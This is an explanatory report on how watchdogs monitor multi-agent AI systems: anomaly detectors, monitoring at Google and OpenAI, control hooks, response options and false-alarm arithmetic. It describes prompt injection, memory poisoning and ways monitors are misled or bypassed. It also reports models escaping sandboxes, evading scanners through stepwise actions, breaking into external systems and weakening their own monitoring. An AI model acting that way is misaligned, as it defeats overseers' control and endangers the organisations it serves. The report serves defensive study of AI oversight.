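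These case studies show that the design can work on a real agent framework, but not how well. He and colleagues report no detection or false positive rates, and they wrote both the attacks and the library that SentinelAgent matched them against. In the email assistant, the attacks followed the same routes as honest replies, so SentinelAgent had to rely on its content checks to tell them apart. He and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on the quality of the rules and that the monitor's language model can make mistakes or be misled by hostile text.

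### Learning from normal runs

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and learns what a whole run of a multi-agent system normally looks like. Its logging layer, one of three, records when the application and each agent start and finish, every call to a language model or tool, the time and tokens each agent uses, and the text it produces.

The detection layer uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal runs reconstructs similar runs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. Suppose two measurements of a run, the number of tool calls and the duration, are scaled so that a typical value is 1. If the autoencoder reconstructs a run of (1.0, 0.5) as (0.9, 0.5), the mean squared error is (0.01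 + 0) / 2 = 0.005. If it reconstructs a run with four times the usual calls, (4.0, 0.5), as (1.5, 0.6), the error is (6.25 + 0.01) / 2 = 3.13.

LumiMAS uses one autoencoder for measurements such as duration and token counts, and another for the meaning of the agents' text. A third combines the compressed outputs of both. Each covers the whole run, so they can detect an unusual combination of steps by different agents.

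In the explanation layer, two language-model agents examine the runs flagged by the detection layer. One classifies each run as a type of failure or as harmless. The other looks for the agent that introduced the problem.

Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on seven small applications, such as a trip planner and a property adviser. They recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each for training, then tested on 200 runs, half of which contained a failure. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text was in the user's request; in indirect injection, it was on a web page the agents visited; and in memory poisoning, it was in a database they consulted. The table covers the five applications built with CrewAI, a framework for multi-agent systems. It compares the combined autoencoder with GPT-4o, a 2024 model used as a judge and given each agent's input and output.

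| Failure | LumiMAS, failures flagged | LumiMAS, normal runs flagged | GPT-4o, failures flagged | GPT-4o, normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 84.2% | 23.8% | 90.3% | 49.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 94.2% | 6.0% | 96.6% | 87.2% |
| Memory poisoning | 60.8% | 65.4% | 89.0% | 29.6% |
| Hallucination | 64.6% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 6.4% |
| Bias | 65.4% | 32.6% | 92.6% | 11.2% |

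These five applications went through seven tests, three of them with direct prompt injection. On average, LumiMAS flagged 76.8% of failures and 26.7% of normal runs. It was worse than guessing on memory poisoning, where it flagged normal runs more often than poisoned ones. The text autoencoder did better there on its own, flagging 71.2% of poisoned runs and 28.2% of normal ones. This is because poisoned facts change what the agents write but hardly affect how long they take.

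The excellent result for indirect injection comes from a test in which the web page made the agents follow one deceptive link after another, so the attack showed up as a long and busy run. Leaking the payment key would add only a few ordinary steps, and nothing in the test indicates that LumiMAS would detect them.

The explanation layer cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average, which would lower a rate of 26.7% to roughly 11%. However, it often classified deliberate attacks as hallucinations, so staff may not look for an attacker.

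LumiMAS takes under 0.06 seconds on average to assess a run, compared with more than 8 seconds for the fastest judge based on a language model. Training takes about five minutes on a graphics processor, but a team first has to collect normal runs, and may have to do so again after replacing a tool. The team also needs some known failures, because Solomon and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that worked best on a separate set of runs, half of which had failed.

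### Finding compromised agents and cutting their links

LumiMAS raises an alarm about a run. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to identify which agents are compromised during the run and stop them from influencing the others. In each round, every agent reads its neighbours' messages and replies. G-Safeguard then examines the replies and selects which links to keep for the next round.

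Its input is the text of the messages and the map of who sent them to whom. A language tool turns each agent's text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector using its neighbours' vectors:

hᵢ′ = COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)})

Here hᵢ is agent i's current vector, hⱼ is the vector of an agent j that sends it messages, and eᵢⱼ represents the messages between them. The function ψ combines the sender's vector with its messages, AGGR pools the results from all senders, and COMB merges the pool with agent i's own vector. The network repeats this step several times, so that each vector also reflects agents several links away. It then turns each agent's vector into a probability that the agent is compromised. If the probability is high, G-Safeguard removes the agent's outgoing links, so that it can still receive messages but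 not send any.

The training data are conversations in which Wang and colleagues assigned some agents the role of attacker, so every agent had a correct label. In most tests, the agents discussed exam-style questions while the attackers spread wrong answers. Other tests used malicious tool instructions or false records in an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues arranged the agents in a chain, a tree, a star or a random network and measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly. The table gives some results for the star.

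| Attack and model | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, links cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| Prompt injection, GPT-4o | 28.6% | 41.0% | 29.1% |
| Memory attack, Llama 3.1 70B | 8.5% | 50.6% | 20.2% |
| Tool attack, GPT-4o-mini | 2.7% | 40.2% | 3.6% |
| Tool attack, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

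Cutting links usually kept the share close to its starting level. On average, it lowered the share by about 22 percentage points for prompt injection, 13 for tool attacks and 16 for memory attacks. But for Claude 3.5 Haiku under tool attacks, it raised the share by 3 to 8 points in all four layouts, possibly because G-Safeguard silenced honest agents whose replies would have helped the others.

Wang and colleagues also trained G-Safeguard on groups of eight agents and applied it, without retraining, to groups of 20 to 80. With 80 agents, the share after three rounds was 2.2% with G-Safeguard and 22.8% without it. With 65 agents, it was 11.5% with G-Safeguard and 50.8% without it. Being able to train on small groups is useful because labelled conversations between 80 agents would be expensive to produce.

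Wang and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard cannot prevent the initial compromise. By the time the system has a reply to examine, at least one agent is already following the attacker. In the payment key example, cutting the publishing agent's links after it had posted the page would be too late.

### Detection without labelled attacks

An organisation that has never been attacked has no labelled examples of attacking agents to learn from. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector on normal conversations alone. For each agent, the detector takes in a vector for the agent's own reply, an average of its neighbours' vectors and an average over the whole group. It includes the group average because several colluding neighbours can make one another look normal.

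To give the detector something to contrast with normal behaviour, Miao and colleagues create artificial anomalies. They take the vector x of a normal reply and push it in a random direction:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

The term ε/‖ε‖ is a random direction, ‖x‖ is the length of the original vector, and α sets the size of the push, which was 0.8 in the experiments. Training then teaches the network to place normal agents close together and altered ones far away. In use, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to the group:

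s(vᵢ) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here N is the number of agents, and zᵢ is the vector the network produces for agent i. In a group of five, four honest agents might have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the one compromised agent. Each agent has a similarity of 1 to itself, so an honest agent scores −(1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 5 = −0.78. The compromised agent scores −(1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = −0.36, which is higher and therefore more suspicious.

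If three of the five agents are compromised and resemble one another, the same arithmetic gives them −0.64 each and the two honest agents −0.50, so the honest agents look like the intruders. The score therefore relies on most of the group being honest. It also suits groups whose members do similar work, such as answering the same question. The shop's encoding and publishing agents normally produce very different text, and the detector would have to learn to allow for that.

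Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard in much the same way as G-Safeguard, with three compromised agents in every group. In the main tests, where G-Safeguard had labelled attacks to learn from, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1 (0.5 is no better than guessing). BlindGuard's was between 0.60 and 0.94. When they trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks, BlindGuard had the higher AUROC. The table gives the AUROC for memory attacks in each case.

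| Layout | G-Safeguard, known type of attack | G-Safeguard, unseen type | BlindGuard, unseen type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The most important result in the comparison for a defender is that a detector trained on labelled attacks was nearly perfect on familiar types of attack but only a little better than guessing on a new one. BlindGuard's scores are moderate, but they are a more realistic guide to what a shop could expect from its first attack. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) compared 25 detectors in *MAADBench* and also found that they relied heavily on labelled examples and that their scores varied with the model behind the agents.

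BlindGuard has an unrealistic advantage in these tests because it flags the three most suspicious agents, which is exactly the number of attackers. If there were no attack, the same rule would cut off three honest agents. Miao and colleagues also tried a version that flags any agent that scores above a fixed threshold. It performed about as well in some layouts and worse in others. In the star layout, prompt injection succeeded in 27.0% of cases with the fixed threshold and 22.0% when BlindGuard flagged three agents, compared with 50.3% with no defence.

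BlindGuard also worked in larger groups. After three rounds of a memory attack, the attack's success rate among 20 agents was 5.6% with BlindGuard and 29.5% without it. Among 50 agents, the rates were 3.8% and 20.9%. BlindGuard kept an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 against one simple attack that Miao and colleagues adapted to the defence. Like G-Safeguard, it acts only after an agent has produced a bad reply. *SAIGuard* (2026) aims for a more proactive defence and uses both systems as baselines for comparison.

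### Detection from inside the model

All of these methods work from what agents write and do. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They reason that an attacker can make an agent's messages look harmless more easily than its internal state.

Their system, AcMAS, records the activations in the model's final layer at the last token of each response. It scales each of these vectors to length 1 and averages those from normal runs into a prototype, μ. For a new response with activations h, it computes the distance

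δ = 1 − (h/‖h‖) · μ

and flags the agent if δ is above 0.12. A response whose similarity to the prototype is 0.95 has a distance of 0.05 and passes, while one with a similarity of 0.80 has a distance of 0.20 and triggers an alarm. No interaction graph is necessary, and about 50 normal traces are enough for a good prototype.

Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with G-Safeguard and BlindGuard on five sets of attacks. In two sets, the injected text imitated the format and style of harmless questions. The other three used misleading tool outputs or false records in an agent's memory. They ran each test both synchronously, with all agents taking turns in fixed rounds, and asynchronously, with each agent acting whenever it has a task, as the shop's agents do. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the five sets.

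| Method | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 |

AcMAS flagged 4% to 7% of normal behaviour as abnormal. The graph methods did much worse in asynchronous runs because messages arrive late or out of step, and the resulting graph no longer resembles the ones used in training. Results from fixed rounds may therefore not carry over well to a working business. But the comparison comes from AcMAS's own developers, and G-Safeguard's scores varied widely between runs.

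Xu and colleagues also measured how isolating suspect agents affects a group's ability to complete tasks. In one test, five agents each had a separate role, such as finding documents or selecting evidence, and the group needed all of them. A task counted as completed if the group produced a final answer, right or wrong. Isolating suspects reduced the share of tasks completed from 96% to 68% with G-Safeguard and 66% with BlindGuard. AcMAS instead shifts a suspect agent's activations towards the prototype and has it rewrite its response, and the group still completed 96% of tasks.

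Few companies can use this method on all their agents, because it requires access to the model's internal computations. A company has that access if it runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. The provider of a closed model also has access to its model's computations, but customers who use the model over the internet receive only text. Xu and colleagues note that some companies keep sensitive tasks on local open-weight models and send harder ones to a cloud provider. In such a system, AcMAS could monitor only the local agents.

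AcMAS needs few normal traces, but Xu and colleagues also used known attacks to set its threshold. Its accuracy fell when the agents moved to a new kind of task, until the prototype included 50 to 100 normal traces of that task. They leave open whether an attacker could shift the activations gradually enough to escape notice. Because AcMAS checks each agent separately, it would have to catch the stolen key at the deployment agent, the only one of the three that was following injected instructions.

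### How far the tests reach

The methods differ greatly in how far their developers or others have tested them beyond small groups and familiar attacks.

| Method | Largest group in detection tests | Test on a type of attack absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelAgent | A handful of agents | None; attack paths listed in advance |
| LumiMAS | Small applications | Trained on normal runs only, but threshold set with known failures |
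| G-Safeguard | 80 agents | AUROC 0.60–0.64, as measured by Miao and colleagues |
| BlindGuard | 50 agents | AUROC 0.73–0.79 |
| AcMAS | 80 agents | Prototype built from normal runs only, but threshold set with known attacks |

The larger groups are still simulations. In many of the tests for G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and AcMAS, the agents answered quiz questions and an attack succeeded when it spread a wrong answer. A wrong answer contradicts what the honest agents write, and a detector can look for that contradiction. The agents that leaked the payment key did not disagree about anything, so a detector would have had no such contradiction to find.

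The researchers also chose each group's members before the run began, and in most tests fixed the links between them too. Real orchestrators may start new agents mid-job and choose which ones to consult as they go. Wang and colleagues suggest that G-Safeguard would work on a changing network because it worked on different fixed ones, but they did not test this. For now, an organisation whose agents change from job to job has better reason to rely on a short list of forbidden routes, which stays valid whichever agents are running.

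## How does a watchdog run, and what does it do when it finds something?

A baseline or a list of forbidden routes has no effect until a watchdog checks the agents' behaviour against it. The watchdog needs a steady supply of records of that behaviour, a way to decide whether they show a problem, and the power to act on that decision.

### Heartbeats and behaviour

The term "watchdog" comes from embedded systems, the small computers inside pumps, cars and satellites. A watchdog there is a countdown timer that the main program must reset at regular intervals by sending a signal called a heartbeat. If the program freezes, the timer reaches zero and the hardware restarts the device or shuts it down. The timer has no information about what the program is doing, so only a missing heartbeat can trigger it.

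A heartbeat watchdog works well for agents that hang or crash. Suppose the shop's support agent must send a signal every 30 seconds, and a timer ends its session after 90 seconds without one. If the agent gets stuck waiting for the stock database, the timer runs out and a new agent takes over the ticket. But a hijacked agent requesting forty refunds still sends its signals on time. Catching it requires a behavioural watchdog, which reads the trace and responds when the agent departs from its baseline or breaks a declared rule.

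A system needs both, because a behavioural watchdog is also a program that can freeze.

### One event from log to action

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is a behavioural watchdog that the company had in private preview in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* follows one example through it. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool again and again, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. There may be no error and no explicit breach of policy. The case then goes through these steps:

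1. The agent's platform logs the prompts, responses and tool calls.
2. A cheap statistical pass over all traffic marks the session as an outlier because of the number of calls and their repetition.
3. A language model reads the full exchange, identifies the pattern as systematic scraping and writes a verdict with a plain explanation.
4. If the case needs a closer look, a third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.
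5. The system publishes a finding in Google's security console. Here it is "resource exhaustion", with critical severity and a probability of 95%.

The finding also includes recommended actions, such as limiting or blocking the listing tool for that user, requiring authorisation for bulk access, and setting an alert for requests that jump far through the catalogue.

The statistical pass does the same job as the shop's threshold on tool calls. A thief and a manager doing the annual stocktake can both exceed that threshold, so a language model also reads the request and has at least a chance of distinguishing them.

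None of these steps stops the scraping. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* explains that the analysis runs separately from the agent's live work to avoid slowing it down. To act on the findings, the application's owner adds code that fetches them, compares their severity and probability with set thresholds, and blocks later tool calls or halts a later turn.

The agent can hand over much of the catalogue before the verdict arrives. Suppose the catalogue has 20,000 items and the agent makes one call per second, each returning 100 items, so the whole job takes 200 seconds. If the verdict arrives after two minutes, the user already has 12,000 items. Google Cloud describes the analysis as "near real-time" but gives no figures for the delay, the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The 95% is the system's own estimate, and it is only a good guide if about 95 in 100 such findings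 turn out to be correct. An owner should check this against past cases before letting the estimate trigger a block.

Customers can also misread the product's list of "monitored" agents. An agent appears there once Google's system has recognised it, but its logs are not analysed until the customer turns this on.

### Why the cheap check comes first

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and a language model can review one for 2 cents. Reviewing them all costs $2,000 a day. If a statistical check runs first and sends only 1% of them to the model, the model's reviews cost $20 a day, plus the small cost of the statistical check.

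The saving reduces detection, because the second layer checks only the sessions that the first layer flags. If the first flags 80% of harmful sessions and the second recognises 90% of those, together they catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The first layer would probably miss the shop's 12-call session with an email to an outsider, because its counts are average.

OpenAI uses a similar design for its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers followed by a human response. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, as AcMAS does. The second is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, the third layer, an investigating agent, reconstructs the case and can run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive workloads, a final automated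 step compares the transcript with network logs before determining whether to alert a person, according to *OpenAI* (2026), a report by the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI.

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. A bad session that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of being sampled, so random sampling is a poor way to stop any particular attack. It is much better at revealing a gap that lets bad sessions through repeatedly, because the chance of sampling at least one of n such sessions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 sessions and 90% for 45.

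OpenAI skips the probes for the riskiest work, which is training runs for its most advanced models and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. This work goes straight to the reviewer, which checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. A turn can last a long time, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

### Before the action or after it

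A watchdog can check an action before it happens or review it afterwards.

| | Check before the action | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits for each verdict | None |
| Cost | One check for every action covered | Can be limited to flagged or sampled sessions |
| Harm prevented | Can stop the first harmful action | Can stop only later ones |
| Information | The trace so far | The whole session and its results |

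The delay depends on the kind of check. A rule in ordinary code, such as "the recipient must be the customer who wrote the ticket", takes a tiny fraction of a second. A language model might take 8 seconds per call, which would add 96 seconds to a 12-call session if every call waited for it. If only the refund request and the email to the customer waited, the delay would be 16 seconds.

When to check an action should depend on how easily the shop can undo it. A stock query does little harm by itself, so a review afterwards is enough. A payment, an email to an outsider or a page on the public website is hard or impossible to undo, so it should wait for a check.

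Checking beforehand requires a hook, which is a place in the agent's software where another program can step in. Many agent frameworks have hooks, but each has its own kind, so a company that uses three frameworks may have to write the same rule three times. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is an attempt to fix this. It says it defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies can be enforced through them, so that the same controls can move between frameworks. The standard reached version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on 2 September that it had received the standard as a donation.

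According to the Agent Control Standard initiative's launch announcement, a hook fires when the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or calls on another agent. The software then evaluates the action and returns a verdict of allow, deny or modify before the action takes effect. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds two more verdicts, ask and defer. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, a vendor that helped found the standard. The standard also covers a common format for traces and a live inventory of each agent's models, tools and memory stores. The inventory would help with the silent model changes that can spoil a baseline.

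Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with the same initials. It has eight points for checks, from the agent's startup to its shutdown. In Microsoft's example, which is close to the shop's rule, an email agent may not write to external recipients, so a policy reads the address just before the email tool runs and returns "deny" if it is external. The checker keeps no memory between calls, so if a rule depends on earlier events, such as whether the agent has read a confidential document, the software that runs the agent has to supply that history with every request. A rule about the path from the secure store to the website would fail if the history left out the store.

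Both projects are young. They specify where a check happens and what form the verdict takes, but leave each company to write a check that can recognise an attack.

### Judging a sequence of actions

Checking each action separately still misses harm that builds up over many permitted steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes this problem in a model trained to work alone for very long periods. When staff began to use it, the model often kept trying after it reached a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped. Told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another task it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model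 got past it through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the case and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. However, OpenAI gives no counts, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage, but only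 because it happened to time out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account. The first safeguards were deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned them to interrupt people less often. This matters because the alerts go to the person who wants the work finished, and that person is likely to check them less carefully after repeated false alarms.

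### Choosing a response

Operators have a range of responses, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | In the shop | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Staff receive a message and the agent carries on | A few minutes of someone's time |
| Ask a person | A refund waits for approval | One customer waits |
| Block the call | The refund request fails and other work continues | One customer gets no refund |
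| Pause | The agent stops but keeps its place | All its open tickets wait |
| Revoke credentials | Its access to email and the stock database ends | Anything else using the same keys stops too |
| Quarantine | The agent loses contact with tools and other agents while staff examine it | Someone has to investigate and reassign its tickets |
| Terminate | The agent's process ends | Unfinished work is lost, perhaps halfway through |

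The order can change with the system. Ending an agent that exists for a single ticket does little damage, but revoking a key that twenty agents share could halt the whole operation for an afternoon. This is a good reason to give each agent its own credentials.

How sure the watchdog has to be depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that a response would prevent and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives

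p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a response would prevent £500 of false refunds. A short pause that costs £5 in delay is worthwhile if p, the probability that the alarm is real, is above 5/505, or about 1%. Shutting down all the support agents for an hour at a cost of £200 is worthwhile if p is above 200/700, or about 29%. A weak signal can therefore justify a pause while someone investigates, but a shutdown needs a stronger one.

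Some frameworks also offer gentler responses. Strands Agents' *Interventions* lists five decisions that a check can return: proceed, deny, guide, confirm and transform. Guidance suits an agent that has misunderstood its task but not a hijacked one, which may keep following the attacker's text regardless.

Staff should also save the evidence before they terminate anything. Ending a process can erase the agent's working memory, including the text that hijacked it. If the trace doesn't contain that text, staff won't know which ticket to remove from the queue.

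### A test of intervention

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested whether stepping in midway through a task improves the outcome. Its "rogue" agents were confused rather than hijacked. In the main game, agents must pick a culprit from a line-up. In one version, the first agent knows what the culprit looks like, the second knows what all the suspects look like, and they exchange messages to work out who it is. A single wrong accusation ends the game.

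The monitor looks for uncertainty. Whenever an agent names a suspect, the model behind it has assigned a probability to each possible next word, and the monitor measures how spread out these are, partly by their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An agent that assigns a 90% probability to one suspect and 10% to another has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which rises to 1 bit if it assigns 50% to each. A simple classifier, trained on earlier games that succeeded or failed, estimates the chance of success from such measures and the number of turns played. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system wipes the shared conversation and the agents start again. Barbi and colleagues allowed one or two resets per game.

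The table gives results for one model, Qwen-2.5-72B, in the two-agent version.

| Set-up | Games solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| One reset of the conversation | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Two resets of the conversation | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Reset of the conversation, worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Reset of the flagged agent's step only | 56.6% | 20.1 |

Some of the gain might have come simply from having a second attempt. The worst monitor's result suggests that this effect was small, because its resets took up almost as many turns as the single reset but added only about two points. The largest gain in the game, 17.4 points, came with Llama-3.1-70B, 14 suspects and two resets.

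The second environment was a simulation in which agents share a stock of fish and must avoid using it up. Catches are irreversible, so the system could only rerun the latest discussion. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the stock survived in 55% of games, up from 35%. With only 20 test games, the margins of error were about 20 points either way, as large as the gain. With GPT-4o, the stock already survived in every game, and efficiency rose from 69.1% to 76.0%.

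Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 of the monitor's alarms in the line-up game. In 48%, an agent had shared false information. Another 28% involved an agent that kept repeating a question, forgot its role or failed to recall something it had been told. They found no clear fault in the remaining 24%, which were probably false alarms.

The most useful result for a defender is that resetting only the flagged agent's step did not help, because the false information was still in the shared conversation and could mislead the agent again. The same would happen in the shop if staff restarted a hijacked support agent but left the injected ticket in its queue. They would first have to remove the ticket and any notes the agent had written from it.

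The monitor itself would transfer less well, because it detects hesitation, and an agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions may carry them out without hesitating.

### When people have to decide

An alarm that needs a human decision is only as fast as the person who receives it. OpenAI set rules for this in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during evaluations in which its behavioural monitors were not running. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a system connected to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, as well as its actions. The rules are as follows:

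- The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
- The gravest alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment.
- If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

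The third rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Without it, an unclear case that comes up overnight can easily run on until someone senior wakes up. OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate an evaluation automatically if the people paged do not respond within a short time, which would be a heartbeat watchdog for the staff.

Notification and a decision can take thirty minutes each, and an hour is a long time for an agent that acts every second. OpenAI's monitors have sometimes been quicker. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to Diario TI.

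The round-the-clock cover seems narrower than the August rules suggest. *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (Diario TI, 2026) reports that alerts reach human responders only during working hours, except during the training of the most advanced models, and that alerts are switched off for internal Codex traffic. An attack that starts on a Friday evening could then run all weekend. A company without night staff would do better to let the watchdog pause the agent automatically and have a person review the case in the morning.

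### Protecting the watchdog

The platform that runs the agent should write the trace, because a hijacked agent could leave things out of a trace it wrote itself. The trace should be stored where the agent can neither change nor delete it. The agent should also have no control over the watchdog's settings or alert list, including for any new process the agent starts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that coding agents at OpenAI weakened monitoring they were able to change, and that the company now plans to terminate workloads whose monitoring falls short.

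Some traffic may never reach the watchdog. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July, Diario TI reports. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found. The shop can look for such gaps by comparing the number of sessions the agents ran each day with the number the watchdog read. If the agents ran 1,000 and the watchdog read 900, someone should find the other 100.

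A watchdog is safer with its own credentials, because anyone who steals an account it shares with the support agent can interfere with both. Google's system reads the logs through its own service accounts, which need only read permission. A watchdog that intervenes also needs a few other permissions, such as the right to pause an agent. It doesn't need to pay refunds or email customers, and an attacker who takes it over gains much less if it lacks those rights.

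The shop also has to decide in advance what happens when the watchdog breaks. A check can fail open, so that actions go ahead unchecked, or fail closed, so that they stop. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* fails closed by returning "deny" if an error occurs while it evaluates a policy. Failing closed is right for payments, even though a checker that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and the shop would pay no refunds during those minutes. Failing open is probably better for stock queries.

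Failing closed is harder when the watchdog reviews actions afterwards, because the agent isn't waiting for approval. If the watchdog crashes, the agent carries on, and the absence of alarms makes it look as if nothing is wrong. The solution is a heartbeat, a signal that the watchdog sends to the refund agent every minute. If five minutes pass without one, the refund agent stops paying refunds or falls back to a very low limit.

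**Protection against injected text.** A watchdog built on a language model reads the same hostile tickets as the agent, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too. According to Diario TI, David Rein of METR spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of the monitoring at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and found that very basic manipulation attempts misled the monitors.

The shop can limit the damage by giving the model that reads the traces no tools and accepting only a fixed form of answer from it, such as a category and a probability. Injected text could then cause a wrong verdict but could not make the watchdog do anything else. The shop should also run a rule in ordinary code alongside the model, such as a program that compares the recipient's address with the customer's. Instructions injected into the ticket cannot change how that program behaves, because it never interprets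 the ticket's prose. Neither check should be able to cancel the other's alarm.

### A watcher built on the same model

If the agent and the watchdog use the same model, a text that deceives one may well deceive the other. Suppose an injected ticket hijacks the support agent in 10% of attempts, and the watchdog normally misses 10% of hijacked sessions. If the failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts succeed unnoticed. If the tickets that fool the agent are also the ones most likely to fool the watchdog, and it misses half of those sessions, 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of attempts succeed unnoticed. The shop has to test the watchdog on attacks that have already worked against the agent, because ordinary bad traces wouldn't reveal the difference.

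Even if a watchdog runs on the same model as the agent, it may spot a trick in the finished trace that worked on the agent mid-task, because it has different instructions, has no task to finish and can see how the session developed. Using a different model does not guarantee detection, since models trained on similar data can share weaknesses.

A weaker watchdog model may fail to understand what a more capable agent is doing. TraceAegis, for example, missed far more wrong content with Gemma than with stronger models. Diario TI reports that Anthropic nevertheless uses weaker models to review its internal agents after they have acted. This may still work if the watchdog's job is easier than the agent's, for example if it only has to notice that a refund has no matching complaint.

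Adding a different source of information is probably more valuable than changing the model. OpenAI's final automated layer compares the transcript with network logs, which record a connection regardless of what the agent wrote about it. Monitors that read the chain of thought depend on what the agent writes, and the companies that use them regard that source as fragile. A model trained to avoid alarms from such a monitor may learn to keep the evidence out of its reasoning without changing its behaviour. Anthropic says it does not train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating during training.

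## How many real problems do these detectors catch, and at what cost in false alarms?

When harmful sessions are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it seldom makes mistakes. For example, a company's agents might run 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its detector might have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would flag 9 of the 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so its precision would be 9/1,009, or about 0.9%. Staff would have to review more than 100 alarms for each real problem they found.

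### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1 in 10,000. If π is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the false positive rate determines almost everything. The table applies the formula to the same 100,000 sessions.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
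|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Catching every harmful session barely improves precision, while cutting the false positive rate to a hundredth of its value raises precision about fiftyfold.

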